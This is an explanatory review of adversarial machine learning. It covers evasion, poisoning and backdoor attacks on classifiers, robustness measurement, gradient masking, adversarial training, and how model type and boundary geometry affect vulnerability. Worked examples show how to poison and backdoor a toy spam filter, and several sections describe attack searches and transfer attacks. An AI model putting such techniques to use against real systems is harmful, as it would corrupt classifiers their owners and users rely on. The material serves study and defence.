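# How model and data properties determine vulnerability to evasion and poisoning

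## What does it mean to say that a model is vulnerable?

Adversarial machine learning studies how people can deliberately make learning systems fail, and why some systems fail more easily than others. It grew out of computer security. Poisoning attacks corrupt a system through its training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first of these to 2006, against a generator of computer worm signatures, and 2008, against a spam filter. Attacks on neural networks drew wide attention after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give wrong answers.

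A few years later the field had many attacks and defences but little account of what they had in common. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) tried to supply one in *SoK*, a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", by sorting the published attacks and defences and tying the success of each to structural elements of the learning algorithm and to the training data. They also argued that there is a trade-off between resilience and accuracy when data are limited. Their approach raises the question of which properties of a model and its data determine how easily someone can break it.

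### A spam filter with two numbers

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A learning algorithm builds it from labeled examples, called training data. For example, a simple spam filter might score each message from 0 to 10 for sales talk and for links. Suppose its training data are four ordinary messages, at (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and four spam messages, at (5, 6), (6, 5), (6, 7) and (7, 6). The algorithm averages each group, and the resulting classifier gives a new message the label of the nearer average. The averages are (2, 2) and (6, 6), so the label changes along the line where the two scores add up to 8. That line is the decision boundary, and an input's distance from it is the input's margin.

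Suppose a spammer has a message at (4.4, 4.4). The scores sum to 8.8, so the filter catches it. If the spammer trims each score by 0.5, the sum drops to 7.8 and the message passes. This is evasion, which means changing an input after training so that the model gets it wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly and that the model gets wrong as a result.

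The spammer could instead leave the message alone and tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning. Adding one training example at (7, 7), falsely labelled "ordinary", moves the ordinary average to (3, 3) and the boundary to the line where the scores sum to 9. The spammer's message, whose scores sum to 8.8, now passes unedited. The filter still sorts all eight original messages correctly, so its owner would notice nothing. Poisoning meant to change the answer on one chosen input is called targeted poisoning.

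Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to raise the error on inputs in general, and NIST classifies it as an attack on "availability". For example, adding three training examples at (10, 10) falsely labeled "ordinary" moves the filter's boundary out to a sum of about 11.4, and the filter then lets through two of its four original spam messages.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the spam filter, the trigger can be an odd phrase, represented by a third number that is 10 if a message contains the phrase and 0 if it does not. A single poisoned example at (6, 6, 10) with the label "ordinary" is enough to plant the backdoor. All four spam messages pass once the spammer adds the phrase, and without it the filter sorts the original eight messages as before.

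### What the attacker may know and change

Any claim about vulnerability depends on a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

An attacker who knows everything about the system is usually called white-box, and one who knows little or nothing but may be able to send it queries is called black-box. Grey-box covers the cases in between. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule that cryptographers have long followed. Attackers also differ in what they can control. Evasion requires control of the test input, while poisoning requires control of some training data. Backdoors are the only attacks in NIST's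 taxonomy that need both, which is why the spammer had to plant the example and then add the phrase. Some poisoners can supply examples but not choose the labels.

For evasion, researchers also fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. They usually measure the change with either the ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance, or the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. When the spammer lowered both scores by 0.5, the change measured 0.5 in ℓ∞ and about 0.71 in ℓ2.

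The standard budget for small images is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square and made up of 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by the full 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so scores under the two budgets are not comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled entries from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, where 98 models average 53.44% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and a different set of 20 models averages 76.36% at the ℓ2 budget.

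The budget is meant to capture changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, but it does so imperfectly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people the altered images that a leading model still got wrong, and people misread many of them too. Some of the measured failures therefore don't really reflect a flaw in the model. In malware detection, a small distance is irrelevant, because what matters to the attacker is that the altered program still works. Carlini and colleagues still defend the convention, arguing that it is precise and that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

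### Putting a number on it

The commonest measure of evasion is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. For a classifier f, inputs x and correct labels y, it is

robust accuracy at ε = share of pairs (x, y) with f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε.

In the two-number filter, four of the original messages have an ℓ∞ margin of 1.5 and four have a margin of 2.5. Robust accuracy is therefore 100% at a budget of 1, 50% at a budget of 2, and 0% at a budget of 3. Testing at a single budget gives one point on the curve of robust accuracy against budget, and the ranking of two models can change with the budget.

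The alternative is to record the smallest change that succeeds for each input, then compare averages or medians. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* for 388 pictures of clothing that all their models had classified correctly. They ran an attack repeatedly to narrow down the budget at which it began to work, so they could compare the models picture by picture.

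Researchers measure indiscriminate poisoning by how much test error rises when the attacker controls a given fraction of the training set. Papernot and colleagues recount a classic theorem that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error of at most e if the attacker controls more than e/(1 + e) of the training set, which is about 9% for an error of 10%. For backdoors, researchers report accuracy on clean inputs and the attack's success rate, which is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns the attacker's label.

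All these figures depend on how good the attack was. Papernot and colleagues cite experiments in which an attacker flipping training labels at random had to flip about 40% of them to degrade a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Starting with the labels of points that the model classified with confidence did comparable damage with 30%, even though the model was no weaker.

### How a weak model can look strong

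Researchers can compute the worst change exactly for a straight boundary in two dimensions. For a neural network, an exact computation is usually intractable, so they search for the worst change instead. The usual search follows the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's loss (a score for how wrong its answer is) changes as each part of the input changes. The search takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back within the budget if it exceeds it, and repeats.

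If the search ends in a wrong answer, the input is certainly vulnerable. If it does not, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed it. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Mathematical proof can supply a lower bound, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that verifying even a modest network was often infeasible. Random testing is no substitute, because if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

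The upper bound can be far above the true value when the gradient gives the search no direction to follow, a condition known as gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a large constant leaves every decision the same, because the highest score is still the highest. But it brings the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, on which a standard attack had little success, and divided its scores by constants of up to 1,000. The same attack then gave a much lower robust accuracy, although the decision boundary had not moved.

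Published defences have often proved less robust than first reported. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. Croce and Hein combined four different attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 published models. Nearly all scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) traced another inflated result to a loss surface so spiky that the attack's search kept getting stuck.

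Comparisons between classes of model are especially prone to error, since an attack tuned to one class may work badly on another. Yadav and colleagues tested classifiers that pass the input through a large set of random functions and fit a simple model to the results. One version, the Laplacian, appeared to withstand gradient-based attacks even at very large budgets, but its robustness fell substantially under an attack that only queries the model and estimates gradients from the answers. Athalye and colleagues explain that such a result is a warning sign that robustness has been overestimated, because an attacker with full knowledge of the model should never do worse than one with less. Another sign is an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget.

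A further check is whether attacks transfer, meaning that an attack computed on one model succeeds against another. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer for poisoning as well as evasion. An attacker who cannot see the target trains a stand-in model, attacks that, and tries the result on the target. Papernot and colleagues describe an early case in which a commercially hosted neural network misclassified 84% of the inputs made this way. If the target's gradients are masked, the stand-in's generally are not, so they still point towards inputs that the target gets wrong.

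One defence did hold up in the 2018 tests. Adversarial training means training on inputs that are attacked during training, with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as two nested problems:

choose the parameters θ to minimise the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) that any δ within the budget can cause.

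In practice, the algorithm uses the gradient search described above for the inner problem. It attacks each batch of training images using the current model, updates the model on the attacked images, and repeats. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce it below 47% in their own tests. The most robust model in Bunzel's compilation now reaches 75.28% at the same budget. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

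### Four possible explanations

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four mutually exclusive possibilities for why a robustness gap might remain: no robust classifier exists; one exists, but identifying it takes too much training data; the data would suffice, but the computation is intractable; or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

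A model may be vulnerable because no robust classifier exists, and arguments from geometry favour this explanation. Bubeck and colleagues cite a proof that no classifier can be robust on images that a smooth function generates from high-dimensional random noise. They counter that people seem to classify photographs robustly and with few errors, so a robust classifier for photographs probably does exist, and the proof may assume a data source unlike real images.

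The argument that models are vulnerable because they have too little training data rests on a constructed task with two clusters of points in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn the task in the ordinary sense, but learning it robustly takes a number of examples that grows at least as fast as the square root of d. Bubeck and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data is the main obstacle. They proved that, under standard assumptions about the data, relatively few examples suffice whenever a robust classifier exists, if computing time is unlimited. Limited computing time may well be an obstacle, and they constructed a task in which it is.

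The remaining possibility is a better algorithm. The best defence cited in 2018 was still below 50% on CIFAR-10, and the rise to 75% shows that the methods of the day had not reached the limit. The rise does not settle which explanation was right, because *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that more computing power and better synthetic training images also helped. The right explanation may also differ between tasks. These explanations cover only evasion. A poisoner changes which classifier the algorithm learns, so even a task with an easily found robust classifier could be open to poisoning.

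## Are some kinds of model easier to fool than others?

The easiest model to analyse is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and chooses a class according to whether the score is above or below a threshold. Suppose an attacker may change every number by up to ε. The best attack raises or lowers each number according to the sign of its weight, so that every change pushes the score the same way:

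largest possible shift in the score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The spam filter with two numbers is a linear classifier with both weights equal to 1, so reducing each score by 0.5 lowered the total by 1.

An image gives an attacker far more numbers to change. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a classifier's weights average 0.01 in absolute size, an attack at the standard budget of 8/255 per number can shift the score by about 0.96, even though the average change contributes only 0.0003. Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If the weights are all equal in absolute size and each number moves by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by about 0.017. A model can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail under attack.

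The same calculation works approximately for any model with a gradient, because the loss is nearly linear over a small enough change in the input, with the input gradient as its weights. Demontis and colleagues use this to show that the largest rise in the loss is about ε times the size of the gradient. That size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for an ℓ∞ budget, as above, and its ordinary length for an ℓ2 budget.

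In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to evasion because they are close to linear around each input. If near-linearity were the only cause, strongly non-linear models should be safer.

### Trees, kernels and nearest neighbours

A decision tree is a highly nonlinear classifier. It applies a series of tests, each comparing one number in the input with a threshold, and an ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. The score changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a gradient search.

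Tree ensembles have no gradients, which makes them harder to attack by the usual method. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) instead wrote the search as an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each question in the trees. A standard solver could then find the smallest change that fools the ensemble. The researchers trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked 100 images that all seven had classified correctly. Boosted trees and random forests, the two common kinds of tree ensemble, were among the most accurate models, with errors of 0.25% and 0.20%. They were also the easiest to evade under all four distance measures tested, so their lack of gradients had not made them more robust.

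The comparison is slightly biased against the trees, because the solver found the exact smallest change that would fool them, while the gradient search used on the neural network and the support vector machine can miss smaller changes. But the solver also found the exact smallest change for the linear models, and they were still harder to fool than the trees.

Demontis and colleagues found out why trees can be so fragile by examining forests trained to tell 8s from 9s. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's prediction. The learning algorithm picks thresholds from values that occur in the data, so if a pixel is nearly always black in one class, the threshold can end up very close to black. An ℓ2 attack alters almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to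 cross some threshold in every tree. Small attacks computed on other models raised the forests' error from 2% to between 42% and 54%, while no other model's error rose above 28%.

Forests did much better on Android malware, where the attack changed only a few features per app and so was unlikely to affect every tree. How easily tree ensembles are fooled also depends on training. Kantchelian and colleagues retrained their boosted trees, adding attacked images in every round. The new model withstood changes to more pixels than any other model they tested, but it did worse than the original trees under the other three distances.

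The hardest model to evade in the same test was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, usually called an RBF SVM. It scores an input by comparing it with stored training examples, and each example's influence fades smoothly with its distance r from the input, as exp(−γr²). Demontis and colleagues used γ = 0.01, so moving the input by one unit can change each example's term by at most 0.086. The score is a weighted sum of these terms, so it changes slowly unless the weights are large. The test may overstate the model's robustness, because another kernel-based classifier, which Yadav and colleagues tested with a Laplacian kernel, lost much of its apparent robustness once the attack stopped relying on gradients.

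A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples instead of learning weights, and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Suppose the closest example with the right label is at distance a from the input, and the closest with a wrong label is at distance b. Changing the input can lengthen or shorten each distance by at most the length of the change, so no change shorter than (b − a)/2 can alter the answer.

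The margin therefore depends directly on the training data, and a single wrong label can greatly reduce it. When the nearest-neighbour rule uses the eight messages that trained the spam filter, a new spam message at (6.8, 6) has to move about 3.4 units to be classified as ordinary. If someone adds one example at (6, 6) with the wrong label, a move of just over 0.3 is enough. A vote among the three nearest examples would still classify the message as spam after that move, because two of the three have correct labels.

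### What regularisation changes

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the kind of model from the effect of its training settings. Demontis and colleagues did so by training each kind of model twice, once with weak and once with strong regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights or on complexity more generally. They used linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method), RBF SVMs, small neural networks and random forests. They tested evasion on the handwritten 8s and 9s and on Drebin, a collection of about 125,000 Android apps. They tested indiscriminate poisoning on the same digits and on photographs of faces.

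The table gives the results of attacks computed with full knowledge of the model. Each cell shows the result under weak regularisation, then under strong. The figures are error rates in percent, except for malware, where they are the percentage of malicious apps that escaped detection. The digit attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 1, and the malware attacks could add up to five features to an app.

| Model (Demontis and colleagues) | Digits, evasion | Malware, evasion | Digits, 5% poison | Digits, 20% poison |
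|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96 → 19 | 98 → 27 | 30 → 6 | 34 → 9 |
| Logistic regression | 89 → 60 | 84 → 57 | 24 → 9 | 31 → 28 |
| Ridge classifier | 100 → 83 | 99 → 34 | 15 → 12 | 32 → 32 |
| RBF SVM | 17 → 10 | 49 → 17 | 21 → 5 | 37 → 14 |
| Neural network | about 33 → about 20 | 57 → about 35 | not attacked directly | not attacked directly |

Without an attack, all these models misclassified at most 5% of the digits. Strong regularisation made evasion less successful in every case. For the linear SVM, it mattered more than the choice of algorithm. A strongly regularised linear SVM did better on the digits than a weakly regularised neural network. The benefit of strong regularisation was less dependable against poisoning. At a poison share of 20%, it had disappeared for the ridge classifier and nearly disappeared for logistic regression.

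An example with two neighbouring pixels shows why the penalty helps against evasion. Suppose both pixels have the same value p in every training image. Weights of 5 and −4 give a combined score of 5p − 4p = p, and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 also give p, so both solutions fit the training data equally well. If an attacker moves each pixel by 0.1 in opposite directions, the first score can shift by 0.9. The second shifts by at most 0.1, whichever way the pixels move. A penalty on the sum of squared weights is 41 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so the learning algorithm picks the second, more robust solution.

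A small gradient does not by itself show that a model is robust, because rescaling the model's scores changes the gradient but not the decision boundary. The gradient matters only relative to the scores that the model gives to ordinary inputs. An SVM fixes that scale by penalising training examples that do not score at least 1 on the correct side. An example that scores exactly 1 has an ℓ2 margin of 1 divided by the length of the weight vector, so a shorter weight vector means a wider margin. Different algorithms fix the scale differently, and Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between them. Their weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to evade. The comparison is sound within one algorithm. When the average gradient of the RBF SVM halved from 0.16 to 0.08, its error under attack fell from 17% to 10%.

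Regularisation works differently against poisoning. In an SVM, a setting called C limits how much any single training example can contribute to the weights. Demontis and colleagues set C to 100 for the weakly regularised linear SVM and 0.01 for the strongly regularised one. The lower limit reduces a poisoned example's influence on the boundary.

Random forests were easy to evade on the digit data, but poisoning barely affected them. Their error stayed at 5% or 6% even when poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data. The error of neural networks reached at most 12%. Demontis and colleagues suggest that models with a large capacity, which can represent a rich set of functions, can fit a few odd examples without changing their predictions elsewhere. But they had computed the poisoned examples against other, simpler models, because they had no practical way to optimise them against forests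 or neural networks. The errors may be low partly because the attack was not designed for these models.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

Demontis and colleagues used the same linear approximation to explain transfer. Under an ℓ2 budget, an attack computed on a stand-in model raises the target's loss by about

ε × (length of the target's input gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients).

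The length of the target model's gradient sets how much damage any attack can do. The cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the stand-in's, called gradient alignment, is the share of that damage that remains when an attack built on the stand-in is used on the target. The attack does as much damage as one built on the target if the gradients point the same way, and none if they are at right angles.

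They also measured how much the stand-in's loss varied when they retrained it on different samples of data. An attack that exploits a quirk of one training sample is unlikely to work on a model trained on another. For evasion, strongly regularised models varied less and therefore made better stand-ins. On the digits at a budget of 2, attacks computed on the strongly regularised linear SVM gave the targets an average error of at least 64%, compared with at most 41% for attacks computed on the weakly regularised one.

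Alignment predicted evasion well, correlating with the similarity between the transferred attack and the direct one at 0.99 on the digits and 0.91 on malware. For poisoning the correlations were only 0.65 on the digits and 0.45 on the faces, and the best stand-ins were mostly those with about the same level of regularisation as the target. Some transferred poison did more damage than the direct attack. At a 20% share of poison, the weakly regularised linear SVM reached 41% error when the poison was computed on a ridge classifier, compared with 34% when it was computed on the SVM itself. The direct search had evidently missed the most damaging poison, so the poisoning figures in the table are lower bounds on what an attacker could do.

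Later work on image networks fits the finding about smooth stand-ins. Adversarial training is a defence that makes a network harder to fool, but *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transfer better to other networks than attacks computed on ordinary ones. This held both within and between the two main families of image network.

### Networks that have learned nothing

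The weaknesses discussed so far arose through training or after it. A series of theorems shows that neural networks have adversarial examples even before training, when their weights are still random.

If each weight of a linear model is drawn independently from a standard bell curve, the model's score for an input x of d numbers is typically about as large as the input's length, ‖x‖. The weight vector has a length of about √d. The distance from x to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, or about ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 1.8% of the image's length. With pixel values of around 0.5, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 0.5, which happens to be the customary budget.

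The theorems extend this to networks with several layers. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) trace the history of these results in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. A 2020 proof covered fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from all units in the previous layer, as long as each layer was narrower than the one before it. Work in 2021 and 2023 weakened and then removed that condition. A 2025 proof showed that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, also have adversarial examples. However, its bound on their distance from the original input was larger than necessary, and it gave no way to find them.

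Daniely and Mehalel closed both gaps. They proved that in a random convolutional network, a single step along the gradient changes the answer with a probability of at least 95%, and that for typical inputs the step has a length of about ‖x‖/√d. The argument has three parts:

- The network's score at x is at most some constant a.
- The gradient at x has a length of at least another constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

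The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long throughout that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign.

The proof requires a fixed number of layers, each not much wider than the one before. It also requires a smooth activation function, which is the function a network applies to each intermediate value. This excludes the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a sharp corner. Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for ReLU too.

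The distance is of the same order for fully connected and convolutional networks, so the theorems give no reason to prefer either architecture. They also do not establish what happens after training, which can move the boundary a long way. They do show that a network can be easy to fool without having learned anything false from its data, and that training has to add robustness.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

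Since 2020, the two main families of image classifiers have been convolutional networks, which are older, and vision transformers. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. Early comparisons suggested that transformers were much harder to fool, but some of these comparisons used a transformer with 86 million parameters and a convolutional network with 25 million, and trained the two differently.

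Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared a more closely matched pair: ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million. They trained both for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the two reached almost the same accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. They then repeated the training with attacked images at a budget of 4/255 and tested both models with AutoAttack. The transformer's robust accuracy was 35.50%, compared with 26.41% for the convolutional network.

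Almost the whole gap came from the activation function. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, while transformers use GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. When Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50, its robust accuracy rose to 35.51%. They attribute the gain to removing ReLU's sharp corner, which they say weakens adversarial training.

Training also affected how well models withstood attacks that paste small textured patches onto an image. The transformer classified 47.7% of these images correctly and the convolutional network 19.7%, but the transformer had trained on images that were cut up and mixed together. The convolutional network reached 52.4% when its training included two of the same techniques.

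Even this match was imperfect, because Bai and colleagues had to give each network a training recipe that suited it. The transformer's optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, made adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapse, and the convolutional recipe lowered the transformer's robust accuracy by more than eight points. Their result is best read as showing that good training can make the two families equally robust, rather than that architecture has no effect.

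In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger benchmark of 49 published architectures, also on ImageNet, ranking transformers above convolutional networks for robustness to attack. The two studies conflict less than it seems, because they mostly measured different things. Tang and colleagues compared networks without adversarial training, and the transformers led at a tiny budget, 0.5/255. Bai and colleagues also found a transformer lead at about half that budget, where the ordinary transformer scored 22.1% and the ordinary convolutional network 17.8%, but both scored zero at 4/255. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, one standard transformer fell from 22% at 0.5/255 to below 0.1% at 2/255 when several attacks were combined. A lead among undefended models therefore has little practical value.

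The benchmark's ranking also compares convolutional networks and transformers trained with different optimisers, and Tang and colleagues found that the transformers' optimiser made common convolutional networks less robust. The ranking also changed with the size of the perturbation. DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a convolutional network, at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. Models within a family could differ just as much. Two convolutional networks with nearly the same size and accuracy scored 36.6% and 23.7% under one attack. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, behaved more like a convolutional network.

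More recent papers disagree. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own ImageNet benchmark, ranks adversarially trained transformers ahead of convolutional networks. It leaves out the very largest transformers for fairness, since robustness tends to grow with model size. The GELU result is a reason for caution about this ranking, because one small component can account for a gap of nine points. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the literature as contradictory. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) states that convolutional networks can match or beat transformers under controlled conditions and are easier to train adversarially. But it relies on a comparison of ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, the same pair that Bai and colleagues used, so it adds little independent evidence.

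*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) again finds transformers ahead, on a measure of how much a network relies on robust features, which is not the same as accuracy under attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that such comparisons are largely empirical and do not analyse what attention does during training. Without that analysis, it is hard to tell whether a measured gap comes from the architecture or the training recipe.

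*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compared a standard vision transformer with two newer designs, Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence with less computation, and a form of attention that also needs less computation. The standard transformer was the most accurate on shifted versions of ImageNet, such as sketches, and Mamba came second. These shifts involve no attacker, so the ranking may not hold under attack. In the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, convolutional networks ranked first on natural noise but last under attack.

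## How does the shape of the decision boundary matter?

Random noise is less effective than an attack of the same size because it moves an input in an arbitrary direction, and in most directions the decision boundary is much further away than it is at its nearest point.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much further. Suppose the boundary is flat, the input's margin is r, and n is the direction straight towards the boundary. A change of length t in direction v brings the input closer by t times the cosine of the angle between v and n. The attacker chooses v = n, so a change of length r is enough. For a random direction in d dimensions, the squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so the squared cosine with n averages 1/d and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. Hence

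length of random noise needed ≈ r × √d.

For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the factor is about 55. If an image has a margin of 0.5, random noise needs a length of about 28 to change the model's classification. Noise of that length changes each pixel value by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would hide most of the picture.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions but can combine them freely. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times the margin, so being confined to 1% of the dimensions makes the required change only ten times as long. They tested this rule on four image networks of the time, with m as low as 1% of d, and the average result was always within 10% of the predicted value.

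The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, and a slight bend matters over a distance of 55 margins. A boundary that follows a circle of radius R departs from a flat one by about s²/(2R) over a sideways distance s. When s is r√d, the departure is as large as the margin itself if R is about 1,500 margins. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its tightest spot. Leaving out constants that are close to 1 when m is large, their bounds multiply √(d/m) by a factor that lies between

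1 − 0.625 × κr × d/m and 1 + 2.25 × κr × d/m.

The bounds hold only if κr is at most about 0.2 × m/d. Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so the evidence comes from plots of two-dimensional slices of the boundary. The slices looked nearly flat except where boundaries with different classes met. A few slices can easily miss the place where the boundary curves most, so they only weakly support the claim that real networks meet the condition.

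### One change that works on most inputs

A decision boundary can be nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. A single small change, called a universal perturbation, can fool a model on most inputs. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) traced this further weakness to the few strongly curved directions.

Suppose that, in some plane, the decision boundary around an input is a circle of radius R, and the input is a distance r inside it. If the input moves parallel to the nearest stretch of boundary, it crosses the circle after a distance of about √(2Rr). If R is 50r, that distance is only 10r. The input crosses without moving toward the nearest point on the boundary, which lies in a different direction for each input. So if the boundary curves around many inputs in the same sideways direction, one change can fool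 the model on most of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a version of this and tested it on a small CIFAR-10 network. They used 100 training images to estimate the directions in which the boundary curved most on average. Perturbations that randomly combined those directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, and were a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. Combining the directions towards the nearest boundary points worked less well, though it would suffice if the boundary were flat. The high-curvature directions also partly overlapped with those of a second network, which helps explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

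### A tilted boundary

These results do not explain why training leaves the boundary so close to the data. Two proposed explanations start from the fact that images vary mainly in a few directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10.

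Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary. The two-score spam filter catches messages whose scores add up to more than 8. Suppose it had a third score that was 0 in every training message. Giving that score a weight of 10 would not change any training message's label. But a spam message at (6, 6, 0) would then be 0.4 from the boundary instead of 2.8, because lowering the third score by 0.4 brings the total from 12 to 8.

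Tilting the boundary can bring it much closer to the inputs while changing few of their labels, even if the data vary a little in the direction of the tilt. In an example Tanay and Griffin calculated, the data are normally distributed, and their variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs but reduces their distance to the boundary by a factor of about six.

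They then measured the tilt of linear SVMs trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, relative to a classifier that picks the nearer class average. The tilt was about 4° under the strongest regularisation and 83° under the weakest. Under weak regularisation, errors on the training data almost disappeared while errors on new data rose, a sign of overfitting. The changes that fooled the weakly regularised SVMs were smaller and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that strong regularisation makes linear SVMs much harder to evade.

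Tanay and Griffin also argued that near-linearity and a large number of input dimensions are not enough to explain adversarial examples. They enlarged the digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by about 50. The change needed to fool a linear SVM grew in proportion to the image and was just as visible as before.

Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and they hypothesised that it extends to deep networks. They also suspected that overfitting causes the tilt in deep networks, but later evidence suggests that it isn't the whole cause. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes a classifier trained on 66 million synthetic images. It made most of its ordinary errors on objectively difficult images, yet adversarial examples were still common. Tanay and Griffin themselves found that rescaling each pixel before training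 produced a tilt of more than 85°, even at the level of regularisation that gave the best accuracy.

### A boundary with shallow dents

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a different picture, in which the images form a thin sheet in input space and the decision boundary lies almost flat against it. Shallow dents take the boundary below the images of one class and above those of the other. The shortest way across the boundary is then to leave the sheet, which would explain why adversarial changes are so small and don't resemble the other class. In this model, training first brings the boundary close to the sheet, a phase called clinging, and then forms the dents.

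They saw both phases in small networks with two or three inputs. In a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling. They also approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, which compressed each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructed it. Adversarial changes along the sheet had to be 6.2 times as long as unrestricted ones, while changes perpendicular to it were only 1% longer.

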